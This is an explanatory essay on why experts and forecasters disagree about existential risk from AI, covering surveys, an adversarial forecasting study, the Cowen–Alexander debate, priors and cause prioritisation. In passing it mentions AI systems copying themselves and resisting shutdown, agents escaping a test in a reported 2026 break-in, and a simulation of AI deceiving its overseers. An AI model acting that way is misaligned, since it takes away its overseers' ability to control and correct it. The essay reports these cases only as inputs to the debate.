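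The two groups would give fairly similar answers to the question "Is AI a grave danger to humanity?" if it gave no date. People who argue about that undated question may be talking past each other, because one has this century in mind and the other the next ten centuries. The researchers changed the time span and the list of outcomes together, so it is impossible to tell which change narrowed the gap more. The label "sceptic" can also mislead, since one participant in that group said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

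The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers proposed about 250, and the participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if years passed without it. But on average the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

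Part of the reason is arithmetical. Someone who gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that new evidence will raise that probability to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. A confident sceptic therefore has to expect small changes in their estimate.

The two groups also wanted to know different things. The questions the concerned group found most informative were mostly about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power. Evidence that resolved one group's doubts would often not persuade the other.

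Even a question written to avoid vagueness can be read in different ways. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if people learned only that an AI system had resisted being shut down, a worried forecaster might picture it defying a government, and a sceptic something that met the criteria on a technicality. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 could divide people in the same way, since the agents escaped from a test but OpenAI could still switch them off.

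The disagreement on these questions reflected deeper differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. This resembles the disagreement between Andreessen and Yudkowsky over evidence, and better definitions of AI terms would not resolve it.

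There were only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them for disagreeing strongly and being pleasant to work with. Most of the sceptics had already argued about AI for months in the tournament. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would respond to hearing the arguments for the first time.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar words

Many researchers who build AI may be in that position. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop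 a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

People partly disagree about the future and partly picture different things when they hear "AI". Those who spend the day correcting a program's mistakes think of software, while those who study hypothetical superintelligence think of something more like a new species. The second group have also been slightly less likely to know the standard concepts of machine learning.

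Some of the survey's statements were vague enough for people in both camps to accept. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Since these add up to 120 per cent, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve researchers' attention. But a newspaper could report either result as the experts' view.

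Field also asked the experts about technical terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any ambitious AI system would seek resources and avoid being switched off. His abstract reports that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of the term. This conflicts with his own table, in which 37 per cent knew at least a little about it and the other 63 per cent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

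Even on the higher figure, most respondents did not know a concept that much of the argument for AI risk depends on, and the least concerned tended to know the least. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with its basic concepts. That would probably do some good, but it may not make anyone more worried. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same correlation. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had read the arguments and could explain them, but their views hardly changed.

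A more basic weakness of the survey is its sample. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 per cent responded. People with strong feelings about AI risk were probably more likely to reply, and that alone could make the two clusters look more distinct than they are among AI researchers as a whole. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

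### Safety and ethics

Researchers who do take AI risk seriously are divided too. Roughly, people in AI safety study how AI systems fail or escape control, including failures that have not happened yet, and people in AI ethics study injustice and other harms that AI systems already cause. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. The words most typical of ethics papers concerned topics such as racial disparity, facial recognition and the right to contest a decision. Those most typical of safety papers concerned catastrophic risk, technical bugs and hidden "backdoors" in models.

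Researchers in both fields also worry about unreliable tests of AI systems, weak governance and the difficulty of understanding how a system reaches its output. But they may use the same word to mean different things. In an ethics paper, an "explanation" is often something that a rejected loan applicant can use to challenge the decision. In a safety paper, it is more likely to be an account of which parts inside the model produced the output. A developer could provide that account without helping the applicant understand the decision. If a law required AI to be explainable without defining the term, researchers in both fields might support it and later find that they wanted different things.

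Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe one way in which the fields avoid the problem. Researchers from both attend the same conferences and present their own priorities, but neither side asks the other a difficult question. Unlike in the confusion over AGI, they may understand every word and still talk past each other, because one side is answering "What could go most wrong?" and the other "Whom is AI hurting now?" They come into conflict when they have to share money, public attention and legislators' time.

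The wording of safety papers has become more similar to that of ethics papers over the years, which suggests the fields are moving closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh offer this interpretation cautiously, since researchers in both fields may now be using the same chatbots to polish their prose. The ethics papers they compared also came from just two conferences, so the comparison leaves out a good deal of work in law and philosophy.

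### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The ethics side's sharpest complaint is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is harming today. Some optimists about existential risk say this too. In the podcast interviews, Koçak and colleagues found four guests who argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions and crowds out more concrete problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not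 make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that public fear of one danger must displace fear of another. But reading a headline takes only seconds, while money and committee time are limited. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on superintelligence cannot give the same million to research on biased hiring software, and a parliamentary committee that uses its one hearing on extinction has none left for policing. To find out whether concern about one risk takes resources from another, researchers would need to follow budgets, news coverage and legislation over several years.

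If talk of extinction takes resources from more urgent problems, that is a reason to divide the resources differently or to talk about something else, but it is not evidence that AI systems are less likely to cause extinction. Likewise, people who fear extinction cannot dismiss present harms merely because extinction would be worse.

### Suspicion of motives

People on both sides also attribute the disagreement to their opponents' motives. One podcast guest argued that fear of extinction reflects the anxiety of prominent men who are used to being the smartest person around and don't want a machine to replace them. Others said that fear of doom is a way to control regulation. Six pessimistic guests blamed complacency and denial, including that of researchers who avoid the subject because it unsettles them. Any of these explanations could be true of some people, but Koçak and colleagues make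 no claims about why the guests argue as they do, since a transcript records only the reasons people give.

Suspicion can obstruct a conversation even when every term is clear. If listeners believe a company warns of extinction to burden smaller competitors with regulation, they will see a more precise warning as better marketing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that some critics attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, while some people in AI safety dismiss AI ethics as irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. They think this hardens the division, puts off newcomers and leaves little room for people with mixed or uncertain views.

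Motives are still worth knowing when a listener has to take someone's word. Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's assurance about the safeguards on its public products, for example, so it matters that the company benefits from being believed. But anyone can examine LeCun's argument that good AI systems would contain rogue ones, and its strength does not depend on whether he has worked for a technology company.

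The adversarial collaboration suggests that people can disagree without distrusting each other. Moderators stepped in when discussions became combative, and most participants in both groups were satisfied with the other side, but their estimates stayed far apart. Trust seems to matter more to whether people change their minds. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their views on AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. If they are right, one well-known sceptic who became worried might influence other sceptics more than a better argument from somebody they distrust.

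## Does not knowing what will happen mean that things will be fine?

If people can argue for eight weeks, understand one another and still end up far apart, perhaps nobody knows what AI will do. Some people find this reassuring because they think that if nobody can foresee the future, there is no particular reason to expect a catastrophe. Two American bloggers debated this reasoning in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

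### Printing, fire and a starship

The economist Tyler Cowen began the exchange with a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He argues that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring some. He thinks people can predict its effects imperfectly in the short term, but not in the medium or long term. Nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw the scientific revolution, or the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Someone who thought hard about fire when it was new might have concluded that everything would burn. Cowen thinks people were right to adopt both printing and fire.

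He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about predictions of catastrophe. In his view, an AI catastrophe is a distant possibility, like every other specific future. He also thinks that arguing about the subject makes people too gloomy, because it is much easier to describe how everything might end than how a complicated society will adapt. As a result, disaster seems more predictable the longer people talk.

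Scott Alexander replied a few days later in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarizes Cowen as moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", and calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Alexander thought humanity would probably survive, so he objected more to Cowen's reasoning than to his optimism. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Not knowing what would happen next would not reassure anyone.

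The starship is a clear counterexample, so it refutes the general principle. It shows less about AI, because people would know something about the ship. They could infer from its size that its builders had far better technology than ours, and they would remember what happened to many peoples on Earth when better-armed strangers arrived by sea. The ship is alarming because of this knowledge, and Cowen could deny that AI resembles the ship in these respects.

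Alexander's summary is also slightly unfair, since Cowen never says that everything will be fine. Cowen expects a lot of disruption, some of it bad, and has funded work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). But he calls catastrophe a distant possibility, and Alexander reasonably asks whether that means 33 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent. Alexander also asks how Cowen could know that it is distant, and suggests three possible answers: catastrophes of this kind are rare, there are many other possible outcomes, or nobody has proved the danger.

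### Counting futures

If humanity dies out in only one of a hundred possible futures, the chance of extinction is not necessarily 1 per cent, because the count depends on how many harmless futures someone thinks of. Alexander illustrates this with the starship. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy some uranium or settle on Venus, or they might have died long ago. By counting possibilities this way, anyone could make the chance of an attack look as small as they like without making the ship any safer.

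The calculation relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probabilities if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the rule gives catastrophe a 50 per cent chance. If we divide it into 100 scenarios and only one is catastrophic, the chance is 1 per cent. If we describe the catastrophes in more detail, so that they make up 30 of the 100 scenarios, it is 30 per cent. The chance changes each time, although we have learned nothing about AI. The rule works for a die because we know that its six faces are alike, and we have no such knowledge about these scenarios.

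Cowen is right that every specific future is unlikely, but many of them could include a catastrophe, and their chances add up. The chance of being dealt any particular hand of 13 cards is about 1 in 635 billion, yet about 70 per cent of hands contain an ace.

Alexander's own rule has the same problem. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic" (he made the words up), you should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But at most one of these three statements about the year 2100 can be true: AI has wiped out humanity, people are alive but AI has trapped them in a permanent dictatorship, and people are alive and free. Someone totally uncertain about each would have to give all three 50 per cent, which adds up to 150 per cent, when the total can't be more than 100.

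Alexander says he reached his estimate of 33 per cent by thinking about the risk from AI for a long time. He mentions this rule only to show that anyone who gives a figure other than 50 per cent must be relying on something besides ignorance. That is true, but anyone who gives 50 per cent must also be relying on something besides ignorance.

### When does a lack of evidence count?

Perhaps Cowen means that a claim has a negligible probability until somebody proves it. Alexander's counterexample is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic when, by his account, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet done a study that could have found any. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only when we would probably have found some by now if the claim were true.

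This matters for Cowen's repeated demand for models of the risk. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) discusses his response, "Model this!", to a paper arguing that natural selection favours AIs over humans. In a podcast interview quoted in the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he said that anyone worried about Covid or the climate can examine models' assumptions and compare the models with data. As far as he could tell, people had discussed extinction from AI seriously for 20 years without producing a single model. He also asks optimists for models. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, quotes him advising a writer who doubts climate catastrophe to publish with actual models and see whether the work survives peer review.

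A model could help. One reader of the forum post compares two things that improve themselves. In the computer game *Factorio*, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A program that makes software run faster can also be applied to itself, but this doesn't lead to explosive growth. Whether AI that improves AI will behave like the mines or the program depends on how much improvement each unit of effort produces, which researchers can try to measure. The reader sensibly adds that the model needs more work if it implies that a runaway AI should have destroyed us in 1982.

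A mathematical model is not evidence on its own. Carlsmith's estimate is already a model of a kind, but the numbers he multiplies are judgements. Another reader built a simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly worse once they can deceive people faster than people can catch them. By the reader's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not evidence. He was right, because the simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions.

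A third reader doubts that anyone could have modelled the closest precedent. Ten million years ago, an observer might have wondered whether the descendants of chimpanzees would one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. To foresee the danger, the observer would have needed a speculative story about the invention of weapons. So a danger can be real even if nobody can model it. But equally speculative stories about the descendants of pigs and parrots would have been wrong.

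Cowen thought a later dispute proved his point. Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) praises a critique of the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. The critic, who writes as titotal, found that the forecasters had given a probability of about 40 per cent to a growth curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years, almost whatever its starting point. A simple alternative curve fitted the past data just as well and gave very different predictions. These are serious faults, and outside review before publication might have caught them. But the disputed curves predict when AI will become very capable, not what it will then do to people. Rejecting them removes one argument for an early date but provides no evidence that AI will be safe.

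In 2026 Cowen also challenged people who expect a catastrophe to bet on it in financial markets. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* explains his reasoning that, if they are right, signs of the danger should affect prices before the disaster. Such bets could work for smaller harms, and fear of AI-assisted hacking has already helped raise the price of cybersecurity shares. They work badly for extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect. People who expect AI to become dangerous also usually expect it to become profitable first. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that safety advocates gave him mostly bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Calm markets are therefore weak evidence that extinction is unlikely.

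### Nobody can stay on the ground

Cowen's best argument doesn't require estimating a probability. In his post on Marginal Revolution, he expects readers to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and he answers that staying on the ground is not an option. Decades of relative safety and slow technological change are ending anyway, he argues, so people must choose between uncertain futures, and AI at least offers large benefits. He still held this view in 2026, when he told readers of The Free Press that "not much" could stop AI or slow it significantly.

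If this is right, it explains why a country can't simply copy an insurance company. According to Hindustan Times, the body that writes standard policies for American insurers released a template in 2026 that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Insurers don't know how to price these dangers, so they avoid covering them. A country can't opt out in the same way, because it will have to live with whatever happens.

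Still, if all the available futures were equally unknown, our ignorance would be no more a reason to speed up than to slow down. So Cowen has to add predictions. He expects immense benefits from cheap intelligence, thinks AI could help with other existential risks, and fears that waiting would let China take the lead. Fortune (2026) also reports that he told a conference AI will change most jobs but not cause mass unemployment. He allows for short-term predictions, and some of these may qualify, but the claim about other existential risks hardly does. His case for going ahead may be sound, but it depends on knowing quite a lot about the future.

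### What a vague argument can do

Most arguments about AI catastrophe provide some evidence but not proof. How much they should change someone's mind depends on the prior, the probability the person started with. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Someone who thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the danger is real starts with odds of 1 to 999. If they hear an argument that they would be ten times more likely to hear if the danger were real than if it were not, the odds become 10 to 999, or about 1 per cent. If they would be equally likely to hear it either way, the odds do not change.

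| Starting probability | After evidence ten times likelier if the danger is real | After evidence equally likely either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 50% |

Cowen's warning about gloom makes most sense as a claim that the stories belong in the last column. If clever people who discuss AI for long enough will invent frightening scenarios whether or not it is dangerous, the existence of those scenarios is not evidence either way. This is a good reason to discount a story that is merely vivid. It also explains why several similar arguments may be little stronger as evidence than one of them. If the probability of danger starts at 0.1 per cent, three independent arguments, each ten times as likely to arise if the danger is real, would raise it to about 50 per cent, while three versions of the same argument would raise it only to about 1 per cent.

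There is little evidence, however, that long discussion makes people gloomier. Neither group in the eight-week collaboration became noticeably gloomier, and Alexander has become less pessimistic since 2023. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he puts his p(doom) at 20 per cent and says he can think of many ways people could come through safely. But he admits he may be attached to 20 partly because it sounds neither too high nor too low, so the fall from 33 per cent is a poor measure of how much his view has changed.

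Ben Garfinkel points out on the Effective Altruism Forum that priors matter most for risks that are hard to analyse, because there is little evidence to move anyone away from them. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to humanity might reasonably put the chance that it is real at 10 per cent. If they could study it properly, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of becoming less worried. Researchers have models and historical data that help them do this for the climate. For AI they have mostly analogies and abstract arguments, so the person stays near 10 per cent and can't rule the danger out, even though their ignorance hasn't made it any more likely.

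Garfinkel notices that the way people talk reveals their priors. Some who fear AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if they started near 50 per cent and needed a reason to lower their estimate. Garfinkel starts low and wants a reason to raise his. Cowen seems to do the same, since The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as never having been convinced that AI will destroy the world. If one person starts at 0.1 per cent and another at 50 per cent, they can agree completely on how strong an argument is and still end up at 1 per cent and 91 per cent.

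### Inventions or successors?

People usually defend a low prior with a base rate. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since it took up farming, and none of them has killed everyone. But a standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which makes the chance that the next invention will do so 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent, rather than zero.

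Alexander replies with a different reference class. He counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species of early human succeeded a less intelligent one, and says that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. By the same rule, the chance of catastrophe is 13 in 14, or about 93 per cent. He doesn't believe this figure, and offers it to show that a base rate settles nothing until somebody explains why one class of cases is more relevant than another. (Laplace's rule is no way out of ignorance either, because it assumes at the start that every possible rate is equally likely.)

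Both classes have obvious faults. People fear that AI could make plans or take over most of the work of inventing, which no earlier invention could do. And no species of early human designed its successor, tested it or could switch it off. Alexander's history is also too simple. Fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived at the same time for hundreds of thousands of years, and many people today carry some Neanderthal DNA.

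From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends putting the risk from AI well below 1 per cent. Its author argues that in large systems, probabilities often end up very close to 0 or 1, just as the chance of 20 coins all landing heads is less than one in a million. This doesn't show which of the two applies to AI, so the author relies on history, arguing that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns long before they produced anything like superintelligence. A reader asks why the disappearance of the other human species doesn't count as evidence too, which again raises the question of which reference class to use for AI.

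Whether AI is better compared to past inventions or to a successor species depends on what AI systems turn out to be like. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says he needs no elaborate theory of intelligence, only the observation that each generation of GPT models is smarter than the last and that this will eventually take them past us. But a machine smarter than people could still be an ordinary invention if it had no aims that conflicted with ours or if people could reliably correct it. The case for the successor species therefore needs evidence about goals and control as well as intelligence. Such evidence would be a reason to move away from the base rate for inventions, however many past inventions were harmless.

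## Is being hard to specify a reason to give a problem lower priority?

A problem's importance is how much is at stake, while its priority depends on how much good another dollar or year of work would do there compared with elsewhere. Even an enormous problem can have a low priority if extra effort would achieve nothing. For example, two people can agree that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century and still disagree about whether to spend money on preventing it, because one of them may think nobody knows what to spend it on.

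### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, devised a way to compare problems using three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that gives career advice, turns it into a formula. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem an added unit of effort would remove, where the unit is a doubling of the present effort. Neglectedness is how little effort people are making already, which determines how far one more dollar goes towards that doubling. Multiplying the three gives the good that an extra dollar does:

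good per extra dollar = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of it solved by doubling the effort) × (share of a doubling that one dollar pays for)

Suppose that solving a problem would save a million lives, the world spends $100 million a year on it, and doubling that spending would solve 1 per cent of the problem. The extra $100 million would save 10,000 lives, at $10,000 each. If the world spent only $10 million, and doubling that would still solve 1 per cent, each life would cost $1,000. Real differences in neglectedness can be even larger than this tenfold one. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for factory farming.

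Difficulty can lower a problem's priority by making the problem less tractable. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and few research institutes work on its underlying causes. But many scientists think those causes are very hard to do anything about. That is a good reason to work on something else, though it doesn't make ageing less important.

However, a problem that is hard to describe isn't always hard to solve. In 1858 Parliament agreed to pay for new sewers in London, largely to get rid of a stench that many officials believed caused cholera. They were wrong about the cause, but the sewers kept filth out of the drinking water, and London had its last cholera epidemic in 1866. Conversely, an asteroid as big as the Moon would be an easy danger to describe but impossible to stop.

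Vagueness also affects the other two factors, scale and neglectedness. It makes a problem's scale harder to estimate, but not smaller. It probably also makes the problem more neglected, because funders avoid what they can't describe, and the first people to work on a neglected problem may find easy things to do. But 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a reason to prioritise a problem only if other people have bad reasons for neglecting it. Having tried and found that nothing works is a good reason.

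### An invented comparison

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the estimates. A well-understood hazard has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 10 million people, or 10,000 expected deaths. A programme that removes 5 per cent of this risk saves 500 expected lives. The same money could instead go towards reducing a vague hazard that threatens all 8 billion people.

| Chance that the vague hazard kills everyone | Share of that risk the money removes | Expected lives saved |
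|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 80,000 |
| 1% | 0.001% | 800 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 800 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 8 |

In the first row, the vague hazard is 160 times as good a use of the money, and in the last row, the well-understood hazard is about 60 times as good. For AI, nobody can make a strong case for one of these rows over the others. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction span more than the range in the first column, and the second column is even more uncertain because nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces AI risk.

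Someone who can't choose between the rows might average them, which gives about 20,400 lives, nearly all from the first row. The vague hazard comes out ahead if the first row has a probability of at least 1 in 160, whatever the other rows contribute. A donor who thinks the hopeful estimate is almost certainly wrong would still have to act on it, which many people find hard to accept.

### How much should a rough estimate count?

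Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended this reluctance in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to ranking options by their estimated value while ignoring how reliable the estimates are. Someone who did this could let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit, because they had wildly guessed that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives.

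Karnofsky's remedy resembles what some review sites do. A restaurant with three five-star reviews is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

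The general method, as *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* describes it, treats an estimate as a noisy measurement of the true value. It combines the estimate with a prior, here the range of values someone would expect before seeing it. If the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the estimate x has an error with standard deviation σ, the adjusted estimate is

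(μ₀/σ₀² + x/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ²).

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. In Karnofsky's examples the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10, so the formula for the adjusted estimate reduces to 10/(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
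|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

An estimate whose error could easily be as large as the estimate itself should therefore count for almost nothing. There is good evidence for shrinking noisy estimates where many similar cases exist. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) studies a planner who has only noisy estimates of what each policy achieves, and finds that taking them at face value can reduce welfare in situations where shrinking them increases it.

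The answer depends heavily on the prior in unusual cases. A few projects, such as the eradication of smallpox, have done vastly more good than a typical one. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 practically rules out outstanding projects, because it gives a true value of 10 or more a chance of about 1 in 10²³. Toby Ord agreed in a comment on the post that people should adjust their estimates, but thought this shape of prior was wrong for extreme cases. The simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) support his view. When extreme effects were common enough, shrinking every estimate with a normal prior gave worse results than leaving them unadjusted.

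The width of the prior also matters. Another commenter, David Barry, started with an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed that this was the work of one of the best 5 per cent of charities in the field. If the middle 95 per cent of those charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, as he took GiveWell to believe, a typical one would need about $4,500 to save a life. If they differed only by a factor of 10, which he took to be the view of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages donations, a typical one would need $260.

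Both widths can be tried on the invented hazards. Suppose a typical programme saves 100 lives for the same money, the estimate of 500 is likely to be off by a factor of about 1.6, and the estimate of 80,000 by a factor of 100. (The calculation applies the formula to the logarithms and then finds the expected number of lives.)

| How much programmes differ | Well-understood hazard | Vague hazard |
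|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 500 | 80,000 |
| By a factor of 10 | 285 | 130 |
| By a factor of 10,000 | 520 | 3,200 |

Karnofsky was right to distrust the figure of 80,000, since the adjustment removes at least 96 per cent of it. But the vague hazard comes out behind in the second row and far ahead in the third, and nobody knows how widely attempts to prevent an unprecedented disaster differ in their results. Karnofsky doesn't claim to know either, and he sets his prior by intuition because he thinks a formula would leave out too much of what he knows.

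Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalls wondering why so few experts seemed concerned, and guessing at first that they had strong reasons. He later concluded that no academic field had taken responsibility for the question. He had also read about philanthropists who achieved a great deal through reasoning, without the repeated trial and correction he used to think essential. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he rated the subject extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability. His example shows that someone can take shrinkage seriously and still give AI risk a high priority. It doesn't refute the formula, and he still wanted people to be more careful with projects that give them little feedback.

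### Is it a mugging?

Karnofsky also used the formula against Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

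Being 99.99 per cent sure that the mugger is lying doesn't help Pascal, because the mugger can always promise more. But under Karnofsky's formula, a bigger promise makes the offer worse. If the mugger promises X and the error is also about X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a promise of 10 and 0.01 for a promise of 100. The exact result again depends on the normal prior, but the idea is sensible. Pascal himself gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the money in his wallet, and a much lower chance that he will return 2,000 times that money.

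At the probabilities people actually give, the case for working on AI risk isn't a Pascal's mugging, although critics sometimes say it is. Even Fodor's 0.0005 per cent is 50 billion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger. A better version of the objection is that any one person's work has only a minute chance of preventing a catastrophe. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* replies that the same is true of voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but the voters together do decide it. If 10,000 researchers could noticeably reduce a 1 per cent risk, each would be in a voter's position. In the mugger's case, 10,000 people handing over their wallets would not make his promise any more believable.

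The puzzle returns if the stakes include everyone who might ever live. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. If the calculation includes enough future people, buying the pint can look like a duty. The invented example avoids this problem by counting only people alive today, and a 1 per cent chance that they all die is serious enough. But an argument that fails unless it includes trillions of future people may be another case of Pascal's mugging.

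### The Englishman in 1780

Another reason to give AI risk a lower priority, one that doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, is that people may have little leverage over the result. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, raises this doubt while accepting that AI is likely to change the world enormously. He imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants the Industrial Revolution to go well for people living today. It is hard to think of anything he could have done, and the same is true of people who worked early on electricity, steel or the wheel.

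Garfinkel then examines more specific reasons to work on AI. AI might cause a war between great powers, but even a fairly large war may not change the distant future. People might lock in a bad decision about AI, but apart from the major religions, he finds few past choices that lasted for many centuries, and fewer whose effects anyone could have predicted. AI systems might also cause a disastrous accident, but in 2018 he thought the published arguments for this relied too much on abstract concepts and on thought experiments such as the paperclip maximizer.

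His standard is demanding because he is asking about influence over the very long run. Preventing deaths in the next few decades takes much less foresight. Nobody in 1780 could steer industrialization, but the engineers who later tested and inspected steam boilers made explosions much rarer. The difficulty with lock-in also doesn't apply to extinction, since extinction would be permanent and people don't need to predict the values of the year 3000 to want to avoid it. Researchers also now have real failures to study, such as the Hugging Face break-in, whereas in 2018 they had mostly thought experiments.

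Garfinkel himself was fairly optimistic about work on AI. He knew of no cause that was highly certain to have a long-term impact, so he ranked AI above most alternatives because it had a plausible way to achieve one. He also thought the work was extraordinarily neglected, with probably fewer than a hundred people in the world working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. The field has grown considerably since then, which weakens that part of his case.

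He also warned that if people stay equally interested in AI while their reasons keep changing, they may be defending a conclusion they reached on other grounds. Accounts of AI catastrophe have changed, from a sudden takeover towards a gradual loss of human influence. This could be rationalization, or people could be learning from the systems that companies actually built. One way to tell is to check whether anyone lowered their estimate of the risk when an old argument became weaker.

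### Effort that backfires

Money spent on a problem can do harm, whereas the worst outcome considered so far was that it achieved nothing. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* describes Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders what prison was like. The participants committed fewer crimes afterwards, so it seemed to work. But similar young people who did not take part improved even more, and a Washington State research institute estimated that each dollar spent caused more than $200 of harm.

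In the invented example, a possible backfire changes the result more than shrinking the estimate does, because shrinking a positive estimate towards zero never makes it negative. At a 1 per cent chance, the vague hazard causes 80 million expected deaths. If the money has a 60 per cent chance of removing 0.1 per cent of that risk and a 40 per cent chance of adding 0.1 per cent to it, it still saves 16,000 lives on average. If a backfire would add 0.2 per cent instead, the money causes 16,000 deaths on average.

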